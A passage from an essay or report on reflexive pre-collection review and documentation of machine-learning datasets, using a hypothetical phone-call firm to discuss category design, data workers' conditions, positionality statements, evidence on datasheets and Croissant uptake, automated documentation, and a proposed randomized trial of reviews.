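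Finally, the team should show the scheme to the people it classifies. Twelve graduate students from one university department reviewed ImageNet's categories. They could spot slurs but speak only for themselves on the other categories. The ImageNet team later planned to let website users report further categories, but the images were already in circulation. Ciston advises teams to involve the people affected and to be ready to change a project, or not build it, if its categories are too reductive or harmful.

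If the firm's staff proposed a label for "nuisance callers", who ring repeatedly and hang up, a former caller might explain that they rang four times before they managed to speak. The staff probably wouldn't have thought of that, and nor would the annotators, who bring their own standpoints to the calls. The firm can't consult everyone, and former callers may disagree, just as people do about reclaimed slurs. It should record their objections and its reasons for accepting or rejecting them. The argument for consultation is strong, but it relies more on examples than on controlled comparisons. In World Wide Dishes, for instance, the ambassadors noticed gaps that the organisers had missed.

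### Why shared categories are worth having

If every team writes its own scheme in consultation with the people it describes, the results are hard to compare. Fabio Poletto and colleagues, who surveyed 64 hate speech datasets in 2021, therefore called for shared frameworks and benchmarks. Wang and colleagues disagree and want each framework to fit its dataset's purpose. Melis, Lapesa and Assenmacher (2025), in *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions*, give a practical reason to prefer shared frameworks. Labels are expensive, and datasets are harder to combine, and their results harder to compare, when their makers use the same term for different things.

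Coarse categories also make discrimination visible. Obermeyer and colleagues could show that the care-management algorithm disadvantaged Black patients because the hospital had recorded patients' race. Yang and colleagues had workers label gender, skin colour and age in 13,900 ImageNet photographs, using only three groups for skin colour and four for age. They could not have identified the under-represented groups without classifying people.

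Luccioni and Crawford reject this kind of labelling on principle, arguing that assigning someone an identity from a photograph without their consent takes away their right to define themselves. Yang and colleagues accept that individual labels may be wrong, and defend them only as a way to estimate the overall mix. They decided not to publish the labels, and planned a tool that would rebalance the photographs in a category without revealing anyone's label. This seems a reasonable compromise for photographs that already exist. A team that hasn't collected anything yet can avoid much of the problem by asking people to describe themselves. Luccioni and Crawford point to Casual Conversations, a dataset whose paid participants supplied their own age and gender.

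Teams can also record finer categories than they intend to report. Yang and colleagues used a skin colour scale with six groups, which they combined into three. Had they recorded only three, they could not have split them into six later. However, finer categories add to the privacy risk, as any extra detail about a person does.

The same approach would work for hate speech. Melis and colleagues broke 20 definitions down into 14 elements, four of which appear in almost all of them: the form of communication, the target, the harmful content and the characteristic under attack. If annotators recorded the target and the abuse separately for the message about men, a developer could work out both Dynamic's label and HateCheck's from the same record. The extra questions would cost more and give annotators more chances to make mistakes. When Paschalides and colleagues had models answer such questions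 one at a time instead of giving a verdict directly, accuracy clearly improved in 6 of 30 comparisons and clearly fell in 11. Human annotators may do better or worse, and the team could find out with a pilot before committing to the longer form.

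## What makes a review reflexive, and who has to take part?

So far, only the product manager and the clinical lead have had real influence on the phone-call firm's record, and both already think the system should exist. If both also assume that a caller in danger is better off when a supervisor joins the call, no question on the form will make them doubt it. An annotator who once hung up on a helpline because a second person joined the call might doubt that assumption.

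People rarely write down choices they don't know they are making, and those with the most power over a dataset have the least reason to notice choices that suit them. Supporters of reflexive review therefore care about both which questions are on the form and who answers them.

### An order for five ethnicities

Much of the evidence comes from two companies that collect and label images for other firms, described in *Documenting Computer Vision Datasets* (Miceli, Yang and colleagues, 2021). The one in Buenos Aires, which the paper calls Emérita, had about 200 data workers, mostly on four-hour shifts at the minimum wage, and recruited young people from slums. Action Data, in Sofia, had three salaried staff and about 60 contractors paid per picture or per annotation, and worked with refugees from the Middle East. The researchers spent several weeks observing work at the two sites in 2019. They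 held 16 long interviews there and 14 shorter ones with managers and engineers, some of them at companies that order such data.

A western European maker of identity-checking systems hired Action Data to collect photographs of faces. Action Data's founder, Eva, recalled that the client asked for "a diversity of five different ethnicities", which were Caucasian, African, Middle Eastern, Latin American and Asian. Eva thought it very debatable whether those five categories could classify the people of the world. But the client had fixed them, managers passed them on, and the workers began collecting without any say in the categories.

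The client was sensible to want varied faces. But a contractor from Sudan might have asked whether to file a cousin's photograph under "African" or "Middle Eastern", and the client would have learned that its categories overlap.

A datasheet would probably not have revealed that the founder doubted the scheme, or why it had five groups. One of its questions is whether a dataset identifies any subpopulations, and Action Data could have truthfully answered "yes, by ethnicity" and given five totals. Miceli and colleagues make the same complaint about the question on who collected the data and what they earned, because the answer doesn't show whether those people could object.

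### Why such doubts stay out of the record

Miceli and colleagues found four obstacles to documenting this kind of work. The most basic is that several organisations make a dataset together and the client has most of the power. An intern auditing Action Data said the company would document its work more openly if a customer demanded it, but had never heard of a customer doing so. Clients also treated details of their products as confidential, which made the data companies reluctant to share records or even keep them.

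The organisations also wanted records for different purposes. Both data companies kept the client's instructions, which Action Data valued as protection if the client later asked for more. Emérita also logged which worker had made each mistake, including mistakes it fixed before the client saw them. Workers who know about such a log have good reason not to raise doubts.

The other obstacles were the burden of documentation and the difficulty of using it. An engineer at a start-up ranked documentation below many other tasks, and Emérita's analyst said it made no sense to spend 20 hours documenting a project when the client had bought 80. Emérita had at one time recorded the same project's objectives in three places. At Action Data, many contractors didn't read English well and struggled with the training documents. A short form in Arabic would help with both problems, but it wouldn't make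 a client accept a sixth category.

Instructions can also discourage workers from raising doubts. Miceli and Posada (2022), in *The Data-Production Dispositif*, studied three online platforms in Venezuela and the Buenos Aires company, analysing 210 instruction documents and interviewing 55 people. One task asked workers to sort faces into "White", "African American", "Latinx or Hispanic", "Asian", "Indian" and "Ambiguous", and to use "Ambiguous" only if they couldn't identify the person's race. These US categories made no sense to many of the Latin American workers. Some instructions warned that people who gave poor answers would lose their pay and their access to the work. Platform workers had no way to send comments to the client. Workers at the Buenos Aires company could tell a manager, but their concerns rarely reached the client.

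Annotators have reasonable grounds for doing what the client wants. Most of the Buenos Aires workers said they would follow the client's interpretation when they were unsure, because the client knew what it was building. A dataset that applies one rule also needs annotators who stick to it. But these reasons apply mainly to the labelling stage. While the phone-call firm is still drafting its rule for transferring callers, it can ask annotators to criticize the wording, and then ask them to follow the agreed version.

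Letting workers write the categories doesn't guarantee they will use their own judgement, either. One client let the Buenos Aires workers name the vehicle types in a road video, but wanted the names in "neutral Spanish", without local idioms. The workers and their managers then spent their discussions guessing which words the client would consider neutral.

These studies are good evidence of how workers' doubts get lost, but weaker evidence that the datasets suffered, because nobody compared them with versions the workers had helped to design. Miceli and colleagues call the 2021 study exploratory and say its findings don't generalise to the whole industry.

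### Bourdieu's three levels as questions for a data team

Miceli and colleagues take their remedy from the French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu, who wanted researchers to study the forces that shape their own work. He thought they should do this together rather than through private introspection, examining their position in relation to the other people involved and to their field as a whole.

Bourdieu identified biases at three levels. The first comes from a researcher's social position, such as class, gender or ethnicity. The second comes from the habits of a discipline, whose members learn to see some methods as natural. The third, which Bourdieu called the intellectualist bias, comes from the scholar's belief that they are observing the social world from outside. Miceli and colleagues apply all three to data work, and a team could turn them into questions for its review.

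| Source of bias | Question for the team | What the phone-call firm might find |
|---|---|---|
| Social position | Who would lose money or work by objecting to this plan? | Annotators who earn a fee per call lose money whenever they stop to query an instruction. |
| Habits of a discipline | Which step do we take only because our field always takes it? | Engineers want one label per call because their models expect one. A counsellor would describe how the caller's state changed during the call. |
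| The detached gaze | How do we help to produce what we are about to record? | Callers wait twenty minutes on hold, so the firm itself causes some of the distress in the recordings. |

The team needs the right people to answer these questions. The engineers may not know how long callers wait, but everyone who answers the phone does. If someone mentioned the wait, the firm could record it for each call so that the system didn't learn to treat anger about the queue as a sign of danger. The firm could also hire more staff, which might help callers more than the system would.

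Such questions are easier to remember if they are part of a decision the team has to make anyway. Martinez Pandiani and colleagues, who paused the project on Dutch family videos, have since set out a protocol that does this. When deciding how many people to include, for example, a team following the protocol asks whether a larger sample would take attention off individuals or simply subject more people to screening. Statisticians would normally consider only accuracy when choosing a sample size.

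Miceli and colleagues had not tried out their framework when they published it. They left the practical guidelines for later work with companies.

### Asking the questions alone

Alicia Boyd, a computer scientist at New York University, designed *QUINTA* so that one person or a team could ask reflexive questions without involving the community they study. It consists of three broad questions: who is in the data, how the methods amplify inequality, and where the researcher stands in relation to the data. Boyd adapts each question to the stages of design, collection, cleaning, exploration, modelling and interpretation. During cleaning, for instance, researchers ask whom they are silencing by cleaning the data and how they could fix it.

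Boyd's case study is about #metoo, which spread in October 2017 after a tweet by the actor Alyssa Milano. The activist Tarana Burke had started the "me too" movement in 2006, but much of the research on the hashtag focused on Milano and famous white women. Boyd wanted to find other survivors of sexual violence.

The questions about neglected groups affected how Boyd chose accounts and analyzed hashtags. Earlier studies had mostly drawn random samples of tweets, in which very active users tend to dominate. Boyd instead started from Burke and Milano and followed mentions to other accounts that had used #metoo. Boyd then mapped which hashtags appeared together. Analysts usually simplify such a map by deleting the least connected hashtags, but Boyd kept those and deleted the most connected one, #metoo itself. This reduced the number of links from 83 to 65 and made tags such as #metooqueer, #metoomuslim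 and #metoodisabled easier to see.

Deleting the largest item on any map makes the smaller ones stand out, so the result isn't surprising. The questions gave Boyd a reason to delete it, but Boyd had also written a doctoral dissertation on the subject and knew what the usual method would hide. Someone new to the topic might answer the same questions and still follow the usual method.

The questions also led Boyd to record what was missing from the data. The cleaning had removed every tweet that wasn't in English, and the largest group of these was in East Asian languages. Indigenous communities in the United States did not appear, and Boyd could not explain why. An Indigenous survivor might have known whether these communities were having those conversations somewhere other than Twitter.

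Boyd leaves the community out because a research team may not have the money to include other people. For such a team, asking itself these questions is much better than not asking them at all. The phone-call firm has a budget and a partner helpline, so that reason doesn't apply to it.

### When annotators examine their own standpoint

In *Label from Somewhere*, Arzberger, Offerman and colleagues (2026) asked annotators to be reflexive while producing the kind of data that developers use for alignment, which means training an AI system to act in line with human values. Annotators doing this work often judge whether a text is fair or harmful, and developers usually keep the judgment but not the annotator's reasons for it.

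The researchers recruited 30 people on Prolific, an online platform for paid studies, and later interviewed five of them. The task ran as follows:

1. Participants described their ethnicity, gender and ability.
2. They noted how each of these had helped or hindered them, for example at work.
3. They rated the fairness of two texts, an advertisement for a secretary and one for a beauty product.
4. They went back to the texts, highlighted the passages that had affected their rating, tagged each with the parts of their identity that mattered, and explained why.

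The explanations contained information that a list of demographic details would have missed. One woman connected the job advertisement with her gender and the beauty advertisement with her ethnicity, so a fixed label such as "Black woman" would not have shown which part of her background mattered in each case. Two women read the same line about the flawless skin that customers deserve. One said it made her feel good because she was unhappy with her skin, and the other took it to mean that she wasn't pretty enough.

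A few people also changed their minds or noticed what they couldn't judge. One had called the job advertisement very fair, then realised that its requirement for native English speakers would exclude people who had learned the language perfectly. Another admitted overlooking the needs of disabled people.

Taking part was a considerable emotional strain for some. One man said that remembering his childhood could be upsetting, and a white woman described feeling guilty about her advantages. Another woman was uncomfortable sharing personal information until she learned that the platform would not pass it on. Other participants did as little as possible. One explained a passage with the single word "Women", and the researchers interpret answers like this as deciding not to put in any more effort or emotion. They also warn that several harmless details about an anonymous person may together identify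 that person.

The study had no comparison group, and people may revise a judgement whenever they read a text twice, with or without questions about identity. The researchers had filled both advertisements with cues about gender, and the form asked for identity tags, so participants were bound to supply some. The tags were not always accurate. One participant wrote about people on low incomes but tagged the passage "Gender". Nobody trained a model on the results, so it is unclear whether the extra information would improve one.

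It was also slow. Participants took 32 minutes on average and earned £9 an hour, or about £2.40 for each text they judged. At that rate, three judgements on each of the phone-call firm's 2,000 recordings would cost £14,400 and take 1,600 hours. The true totals would be lower, because annotators would describe themselves only once, but Arzberger and colleagues accept that the method may suit only high-stakes or contested judgements.

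The firm could ask for reasons only when its annotators disagree. It should be careful even then, because the people it hired for their helpline experience may have been in crisis themselves. They should be able to write "I'd rather not say" and still receive full pay.

### Statements that change nothing

The most common form of reflexivity in published research is the positionality statement, a short passage in which researchers describe their background and how it relates to their work. According to Cordoba's *Positionality statements are relevant for all research*, some journals and publishers increasingly require one. Critics of these statements raise several objections that would apply equally to a "reflexivity" box on a data team's form.

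One risk of reflexivity is that a person can confess to having power and then carry on using it. Subramani (2026), in *Complicity or accountability?*, describes a scholar, called Hotspot, who opens a paper with a list of personal advantages. The list may only admit these advantages, or it may serve to make Hotspot look thoughtful. It may also work as a confession, where "I am complicit" implies "I am now innocent", or as a claim of solidarity that hides who controls the funding. Gani and Khan, in *Positionality statements as a function of coloniality*, add that declaring a privilege can reinforce the hierarchy it names.

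Subramani draws on conferences, workshops and published articles and doesn't count how often statements fail in these ways. The objection is still convincing, and it suggests that a data team can test a statement by checking whether it leads to a decision. "Our engineers are all under forty" fails this test unless the team adds something like "so three callers in their seventies will try out the consent message before we use it."

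*Positionality and Its Problems* argues that nobody can write a credible positionality statement, because the standpoint that limits the research also limits what its author can say about that standpoint. *Positionality statements in science* replies that readers can't fully check other parts of a study either, such as which data the researchers left out, and that describing one's role at least opens it to scrutiny. It recommends statements most strongly where the results depend heavily on individual judgement, as they do in much labelling. The objection also has less force when somebody else asks the questions, because an annotator may easily see an assumption that the product manager misses.

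Other critics find reflexivity vague, slow and self-absorbed. Boyd accepts that it can take too long for some projects and can turn into confession for its own sake. Boyd collects replies suggesting that researchers explain at the start why they are being reflexive, use written guides, and admit which parts they didn't finish. Boyd also warns that *QUINTA* could become a "fig leaf" for people who use it carelessly. Miceli and colleagues similarly worry that companies might treat compulsory documentation as mere paperwork.

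The most important objection for annotators concerns pressure to disclose personal information. *Privacy Research with Marginalized Groups* (2022) points out that revealing one's identity may disproportionately harm researchers from marginalised groups, and suggests that a statement need not include it. Annotators are more exposed than most researchers, because one who writes "I was suicidal at nineteen" has told their employer. The firm can learn nearly as much by asking what in the call led to the label and whether any experience helped, and it can keep names out of the file.

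### To comment, to delay or to refuse

People invited to take part in a review may still have little power to change it. *Power to the People?* (2022) examines the Data Card Playbook, a set of group activities for documenting datasets. The activities may well prompt participants to reflect, but they are meant to improve the documentation, so participants receive fixed roles and clearly defined tasks. Someone asked to improve the answer to one question has no obvious opportunity to say that the dataset shouldn't exist.

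Miceli and Yang met a more direct limit when they returned to the companies in Buenos Aires and Sofia with other colleagues, as they report in *Documenting Data Production Processes* (2022). They held five workshops in late 2021 to redesign the companies' documentation with the workers. The Buenos Aires managers repeatedly declined to invite a client, and also declined a session for workers alone, citing scheduling problems. Action Data, the Sofia company, agreed to both, so 13 workers in Syria could talk without managers, and three researchers from a Nordic university met the people labelling their harbour videos. Workers at both companies wanted documentation that explained the task and the pay to them and carried their comments back to the client.

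The study also shows that participation can become a burden. After earlier advice from the researchers, the Buenos Aires company had started to record much more about each project. Clients found the records useful and asked for more, but the company's staff did most of the writing. One team leader no longer knew whom the documents were for.

The power to comment is enough when the people in charge want the information. The ambassadors for World Wide Dishes could only advise, but they changed the plan because the organisers wanted their input. Comments do less when reviewers and the people in charge want different things. Eva already doubted the five ethnicities, but the photographs went ahead because the company's job was to deliver what the client had ordered.

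If annotators have the right to delay labelling, somebody has to answer their objections. The phone-call firm could let any annotator flag a rule and stop labelling the calls it affects. The product manager would then have five working days to reply in writing, and the reply would go into the implementation diary with the manager's name on it. Some flags would be trivial, and a labelling company with a deadline would hate the arrangement. The firm would also have to pay annotators for the time they spend waiting, or they would soon stop flagging rules.

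People need the right to refuse when they would suffer irreversible harm. The firm's callers and the partner helpline already have it. Data workers may have it formally but be unable to use it. In one project, the Buenos Aires company had its workers photograph their own identity cards and those of relatives to train a system that spots fakes. All of the workers signed consent forms, but some were uneasy. Managers had to reassure them, but a confidentiality agreement kept the managers from revealing much about the client's plans. In 2019, the company paid about US$1.50 an hour, which left its workers below the poverty line. A worker there can't refuse freely unless there is other work at the same pay, and can't judge the risk without knowing what the pictures are for.

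The firm can limit each participant's veto to what that participant has at stake. A caller can withhold a recording, an annotator can turn down calls that are too distressing, and the helpline can keep its own line out of the collection. These limits partly answer the usual objection to vetoes, which is that a few people, who may represent nobody but themselves, could block a dataset that would help thousands.

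Some projects share control from the start. For *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa* (2025), a data workers' union and the organisation PersonalData.IO agreed on how to divide the budget, met every week for seven months, and wrote the data management plan and consent form together. Gao, Jungs de Almeida and colleagues (2026), in *Reimagining Data Work*, held workshops in which journalists and activists discussed the task while labelling news about gender-related violence. Miceli has since helped to start a project in which data workers run the research themselves, as *How We Made Data Workers' Inquiry* recounts.

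The partners in these projects had broadly the same aims, which makes it easier to share a budget. A company that buys labels by the thousand has less reason to share one, and the phone-call firm probably wouldn't. Under the firm's rules, a former caller who thinks no company should listen for danger in people's voices can withhold one recording and have the objection written down, but the product manager still decides whether to build the system.

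## Do reviews and documentation change what teams do?

The phone-call firm's pilots, sign-offs and diary take up staff time, and there is little evidence that such steps lead to a better dataset. Researchers have mostly studied what happens once a dataset exists, such as whether documentation helps the people who receive the data and whether teams fill in the forms.

### Jewellery thieves and 171 faces

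The most direct experiment is a small one on datasheets. For the doctoral dissertation *Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics* (2020), Karen Boyd gave 23 machine-learning engineers an unfamiliar dataset and a plan for using it. Eleven of them, chosen at random, also got a datasheet. (Karen Boyd is not Alicia Boyd, who designed *QUINTA*.)

The plan came from a fictional chain of jewellery shops that wanted software to find faces in its camera footage, recognise repeat offenders and eventually spot suspicious behaviour. The data were 171 photographs of faces, which Boyd had picked from a larger public collection so that about 89% appeared to show white people and 71% men. Software trained on them would probably work worse for everyone else. The people photographed had not necessarily agreed to the pictures being published.

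Each engineer worked for about 25 minutes while thinking aloud. Boyd then asked general questions, such as what a model trained on these data would be useful for, and only at the end asked whether the engineer had noticed any ethical or legal issues.

| When the engineer first mentioned an ethical issue | With a datasheet | Without a datasheet |
|---|---|---|
| Unprompted, while working | 7 | 4 |
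| In the interview, before the question about ethics | 1 | 3 |
| In answer to the question about ethics | 2 | 5 |
| Never | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 11 | 12 |

64% of the engineers with a datasheet raised an issue unprompted, against 33% of those without. Boyd reported no significance test, and with only 23 engineers the gap could easily be luck. If the datasheet made no difference and the same 11 people would have spoken up anyway, a random split would still put at least seven of them in the datasheet group about 15% of the time.

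Boyd had worried that nobody would open the datasheet, but ten of the 11 participants did so without encouragement, and four of them first raised an issue while reading it. One engineer kept joking that its details didn't matter, then reached the question of whether anyone had analysed the dataset's impact on the people in it. The answer was no, and the engineer said, "Alright, now I'm starting to feel uncomfortable." So a datasheet that truthfully reports a skipped step can still do some good, though the photographs are already in the dataset by then.

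Four engineers considered looking for different data, and all four had the datasheet. But nobody in the experiment had to build anything, so it's hard to know whether they would have insisted on different data at work. Boyd also wrote the datasheet, which mentioned the surplus of white men and the doubtful consent. A creator who hadn't noticed these problems would have left them out. The sessions took place in July 2020, during the protests over the killing of George Floyd, when both groups were probably more alert than usual to questions of race and policing.

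The experiment tested engineers who were given a finished dataset. They hadn't made it and couldn't have changed how it was collected. In the phone-call example, they are like a second company that receives the recordings and has to decide whether to train on them. Their reactions can't show whether the firm would have recorded different calls if it had answered the same questions in March.

One result bears indirectly on early review. Eight of the 12 engineers without a datasheet said nothing about ethics while they worked, yet all eight named an ethical issue in the interview, three of them before Boyd had used the word "ethics". They knew enough to see the problems. Boyd suggests that simply asking people could achieve a lot, but prefers occasional prompts because a fixed question in every meeting may lead to a habitual "no". This is mildly encouraging for reviews, which consist largely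 of asking questions, though people in a paid study probably try harder to find an answer than people in a routine meeting.

### Fifty-one tools, few of them tested

In *From Reflection to Repair*, Reynolds-Cuéllar, Wong-Villacres and colleagues (2026) reviewed 59 English-language publications on dataset documentation, most of which they found through a search in February 2025. Of these, 51 propose a tool for documenting datasets and the other eight study existing tools. Thirty-one of the tools date from 2022 to 2024.

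The makers of these tools broadly agree that documentation should make data work more transparent and accountable, but they differ over how. Some, such as the makers of Datasheets, want dataset creators to reflect on their choices, and they tend to want this to start before collection. Others want users to be able to scrutinise a dataset quickly. The Dataset Nutrition Label, for instance, summarises missing values and possible sources of bias so that users can reject or improve the data. A third group wants to repair poor infrastructure, with datasets scattered across storage systems in several unlabelled versions. Most of them offer quick fixes after collection, such as software that gathers file details in the background. Hutchinson and colleagues also write about repair, but they mean deliberate planning from the start.

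Each view needs different evidence. If documentation works through reflection, creators who use it should make different decisions. If it works through scrutiny, users should choose better data, and Boyd's experiment mostly bears on this effect. If it works through repair, people should find the right version of a dataset more easily. Reynolds-Cuéllar and colleagues found little evidence of any of these effects, with a few exceptions that include Boyd's work. The papers that proposed reflective tools did not show that the questions made anyone more reflective or improved a dataset. This doesn't mean that the tools fail, since the first paper about a form rarely tests it, but the 51 proposals are much weaker support for early review than their number suggests.

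The reviewers also counted how many of the 51 proposals involved the people the tools were for, such as data workers or regulators. Thirty did not mention such involvement. Of the other 21, ten involved these people, and only two built what they heard into the tool. Gebru and colleagues did better than most, revising their questions after watching product teams.

Forms designed without close contact with the people who fill them in often ask for things those people can't supply. An engineer may not know what an outside company paid its annotators. Another may have to judge whether pictures from an unfamiliar culture would offend people there. Reynolds-Cuéllar and colleagues see both as unpaid extra work that falls on individuals, when their organisations should be providing the records and the experts. They want researchers to pause designing new tools and find out why companies don't use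 existing ones.

The review's main weakness is that it covers only public material, so it would leave out a company that has run good pre-collection reviews for years but never published anything about them.

### Which fields people leave empty

It is now unusual for a dataset presented at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, to have no documentation. The conference has had a separate track for datasets since 2021. According to *Datasheets Aren't Enough* (2025), its organisers first encouraged authors to use frameworks such as datasheets, then required a valid licence from 2022, and now require a description in Croissant, a standard machine-readable format. *Croissant Baker* (2026) reports that 426 of the 497 papers accepted in 2025 (86%) had a retrievable Croissant file.

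Uptake is high, but a Croissant file can exist without anyone having thought about the dataset, because sites such as Hugging Face, where people share models and datasets, generate the technical part automatically from the data files. The format also has "responsible AI" fields, which cover matters such as how people collected the data, what biases they contain and who labelled them. NeurIPS made these fields compulsory in 2026 (Arda, Yavuz and colleagues, 2026, *CroissantMiner*).

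Arda and colleagues also provide the newest counts, from October 2026. They looked for 30 items of information in 602 papers about datasets, most of them popular on Hugging Face. On average, a paper documented 64% of the items. More than 99% gave basic details such as a name and a description, but fewer than a quarter stated when the creators had collected the data. A language model did the counting for 500 of the papers, with no human check. The table shows some results for 88 papers that people checked.

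| Item | Papers that document it, out of 88 |
|---|---|
| What the data can be used for | 88 |
| How the creators collected the data | 88 |
| Limitations | 85 |
| How they labelled the data | 82 |
| Possible biases | 68 |
| Plan for release and maintenance | 43 |
| Who the annotators were | 38 |
| Personal or sensitive information | 26 |
| When they collected the data | 24 |
| Missing data | 11 |

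A blank field doesn't always mean neglect. A dataset that nobody labelled has no annotators to describe, and some authors put details on the dataset's web page, which the researchers did not count. However, one vague sentence about limitations can be enough for a field to count as filled.

Older studies of the web pages themselves found far less documentation, though their figures are now out of date. *The State of Documentation Practices of Third-party Machine Learning Models and Datasets* (Lang Oreamuno, Khan and colleagues, 2023) found that only 28% of the 6,758 datasets on Hugging Face in July 2022 had a dataset card, the site's documentation page. In a sample of 321 cards, 68% had at least some description of the dataset, but only 17% explained how its makers had created it and 9% discussed what users should consider.

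Rondina, Vetrò and De Martin checked 100 popular datasets on four sites for *Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories* (2025, first presented in 2023). Very few had even half of the recommended information. The documentation gave a purpose for 57 datasets and listed uses to avoid for only two. Two of the 38 datasets about people had any information about consent. One of the 100 had information about an ethics review, and none had an analysis of how the dataset might affect the people in it.

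The difference between 2022 and 2026 does not show a rise, because a paper and a web page serve different purposes. The kind of information that is missing has changed less. *AdaQE-CG* (2026) found that dataset cards were most complete on technical matters and less complete on privacy, legal and ethical questions, and limitations. Papers do better on limitations, probably because reviewers expect a section on them. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026), a study of models on Hugging Face, found a related gap in model documentation, where training datasets were among the main omissions.

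In *Right the Docs*, a study of voice datasets, Reid and Williams (2023) interviewed 13 practitioners and examined the documents of nine datasets. They called current practice "inchoate, inadequate and incommensurate", the last meaning that a reader can't compare one dataset with another. One interviewee described searching a collection for the details needed to balance it, and sometimes not finding them. The phone-call firm would have had the same problem if it had looked for existing recordings with a known mix of speakers.

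The design of a site's form affects what people document. Hugging Face had tags for the kind of people who labelled the data, and 44% of the datasets that Rondina and colleagues checked there gave some of this information. None of those checked on the other three sites did. Two of those three sites listed licence terms for every dataset, against 48% on Hugging Face. People seem to provide the information a form requests, at least when they only need to choose a tag, but a tag gives much less detail than an account of who the annotators were and what they earned.

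None of these counts show whether documentation changed a dataset, because a team can complete a card at the last minute.

### Why people don't fill them in

*Understanding Machine Learning Practitioners' Data Documentation Perceptions, Needs, Challenges, and Desiderata* (2022) examines how people in industry cope with the datasheet questions. Heger, Marquis and colleagues, two of whom had helped write the original questions, interviewed 14 people on four teams at one large technology company in the summer of 2020. They then sent each person a 15-page form with all 51 questions, to answer about a dataset they had recently worked with, and interviewed them again.

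The clearest reason for low uptake was that documentation took time and brought no reward. "Nobody rewards me for filling out paperwork," one participant said. Most participants wanted to write the minimum. When they looked for information about a dataset, they mainly wanted to know whether they were allowed to use it, and thought less about whether they should. Many considered the code the best record because it shows exactly what somebody did to the data, though it rarely shows why.

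Participants gave short answers. Asked whether there were tasks for which the dataset should not be used, five wrote some version of "no". Another said they couldn't predict the future, and one worried that listing past uses would stifle creativity. Participants, even one who had trained to be their team's contact for responsible AI, didn't connect the questions with possible harm until the interviewers prompted them.

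This result counts against the idea that questions on a form produce reflection by themselves, and it contrasts with Boyd's experiment, where nearly everyone found a problem once asked. Several differences could explain the contrast. Boyd asked in conversation, while Heger and colleagues used a long document. Boyd's engineers were judging a stranger's data, which is easier than judging one's own. The jewellery plan was also designed to be troubling, whereas some of the company's datasets consisted of business metrics. If either of the first two explanations is right, a reviewer from another team who talks to the requirements owner should prompt more reflection than the same questions in an email.

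Some participants found the exercise useful. One said it was thought-provoking and kept thinking of other datasets while filling it in. One team had already started writing short datasheets after a dataset turned out to be useless because nobody had recorded where it came from. People who have had problems because of missing documentation are probably easier to persuade than those who have only heard about them.

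Heger and colleagues stress that their study did not test datasheets. They left out the advice on when to answer each question, and every dataset already existed, so participants had little to gain from rethinking its purpose. Ten of the 14 chose data that arrive continuously, which the questions were not designed for. A study of 14 people at one company can't show how common these attitudes are, but the complaint about time is much like the one Miceli and colleagues heard at the labelling company in Buenos Aires.

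### When software writes the documentation

Participants in the company study wanted as much automation as possible. Heger and colleagues did not fully agree because, like Gebru and colleagues, they want the questions to make people think.

Even so, the pressure to automate documentation is strong. Arda and colleagues note that Hugging Face has more than 500,000 public datasets and gained over 32,000 a month in 2025. *MetaGAI* (2026) calls automated documentation "a critical necessity". Of the 51 tools in the scoping review, 17 automate part of the work and nine automate nearly all of it.

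Arda and colleagues had 24 systems read papers about datasets and fill in the 30 items. The best system, the language model Claude Sonnet 4.6 reading the whole paper in a single pass, scored 0.71 out of 1. Systems that split the job into several steps cost more and did worse. Most systems had more trouble with the responsible-AI fields, where the answer is often spread over several parts of a paper. In a separate check, people rated an earlier model's drafts as fully correct 83% of the time. Most of the faults were incomplete answers or answers in the wrong field, and under 10% were made-up answers. Newer models will probably do better.

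Better extraction hardly helps a pre-collection review, though, because these systems find what the creators already wrote down. If a paper omits when the data were collected, the system should leave that item blank. In the papers that people checked, 28% of the items were blank. Software can't recover a decision that nobody made, and a plausible guess would mislead readers, much as Fröhling's inferred target population might.

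Automation can also remove the need to think about what the documentation says. If the firm's product manager has to write the list of excluded uses, they may think of rating staff by their calls. If a language model drafts the list from project emails, the manager can approve it in ten seconds. Arda and colleagues recognise a similar risk in their own work, because their checkers started from a model's drafts. They had ten papers checked again from a different model's drafts, but could not rule out that the first drafts had influenced the reference answers.

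Reynolds-Cuéllar and colleagues point out that somebody still has to check the tools' output and apply the organisation's policies. Some tools also make decisions that their users never see, such as which datasets are too uninteresting to list.

It would make sense for software to record whatever can be counted. At the firm, a program could log the number of recordings, the hour of each call, the quality of the line and every change to the files. People would write the objective, the excluded uses, the consent message and the reasons for changes. This would partly address the complaint about paperwork, though it is unclear whether staff would spend the time they save on thinking. A language model could also interview the requirements owner, asking awkward questions without suggesting answers, but none of these studies tried that.

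### An experiment that would settle it

To find out whether early review improves datasets, researchers would have to randomly assign some teams to have a review and others not to, then compare the datasets they collect. The test in *Designing Data* had no such comparison group.

Suppose the organisers recruit 180 teams and give them the same brief, budget and six weeks. The task should be harmless, perhaps recording volunteers as they ask for directions, for a system meant for people of all ages. Half of the teams spend the first two days on a pre-collection review with an outside reviewer who can send the plan back. The other half spend those two days planning however they like, so that extra planning time can't explain any benefit of the review. Every team fills in a datasheet at the end, so the groups differ only in what happened before collection.

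People who don't know which teams had a review then examine the datasets. They could measure:

- the share of recordings with a valid record of consent;
- how well fresh annotators agree when they apply the team's own categories;
- which of the speakers named in the brief are missing or too few;
- how well a standard model trained on each dataset performs on test recordings that the organisers collected themselves.

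The organisers would also log costs, delays and abandoned projects. A team that gives up after a review may have avoided a bad dataset or lost a good one, so the organisers would need to decide beforehand how to count it. Leaving such teams out would distort the comparison, because the reviewed group would then include only plans that went ahead. The organisers should also say in advance which measure matters most, as medical researchers commonly do for clinical trials. Otherwise, if a reviewed team asked for consent more carefully but ended up with fewer recordings and a slightly worse model, supporters and critics of reviews could each cite the measure that suited them.

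The number of teams needed depends on how much a review helps. If half of the unreviewed datasets had a serious fault and reviews cut that to 30%, the organisers would need roughly 90 teams in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If reviews cut it to 10%, about 20 teams in each group would be enough. Boyd's study had 23 individuals in total, each taking part in one session.

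Paying 180 teams for six weeks would be expensive. Student teams would be cheaper, but they don't have a manager whose bonus depends on the launch date, and much of the pressure a review has to withstand is of that kind. A big company could instead introduce reviews for all its teams over a year, in random order, and compare the teams that had started with those still waiting. But staff talk to each other, so some of the review questions would reach the waiting teams early and make the reviews look less useful than they were.

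Some data problems described in interviews by Sambasivan and colleagues took two or three years to surface. Anyone studying whether reviews and documentation change what teams do would therefore need to keep tracking the finished datasets once they are in use, including any that other people have since trained models on.

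## Can data for general-purpose models be reviewed in advance?

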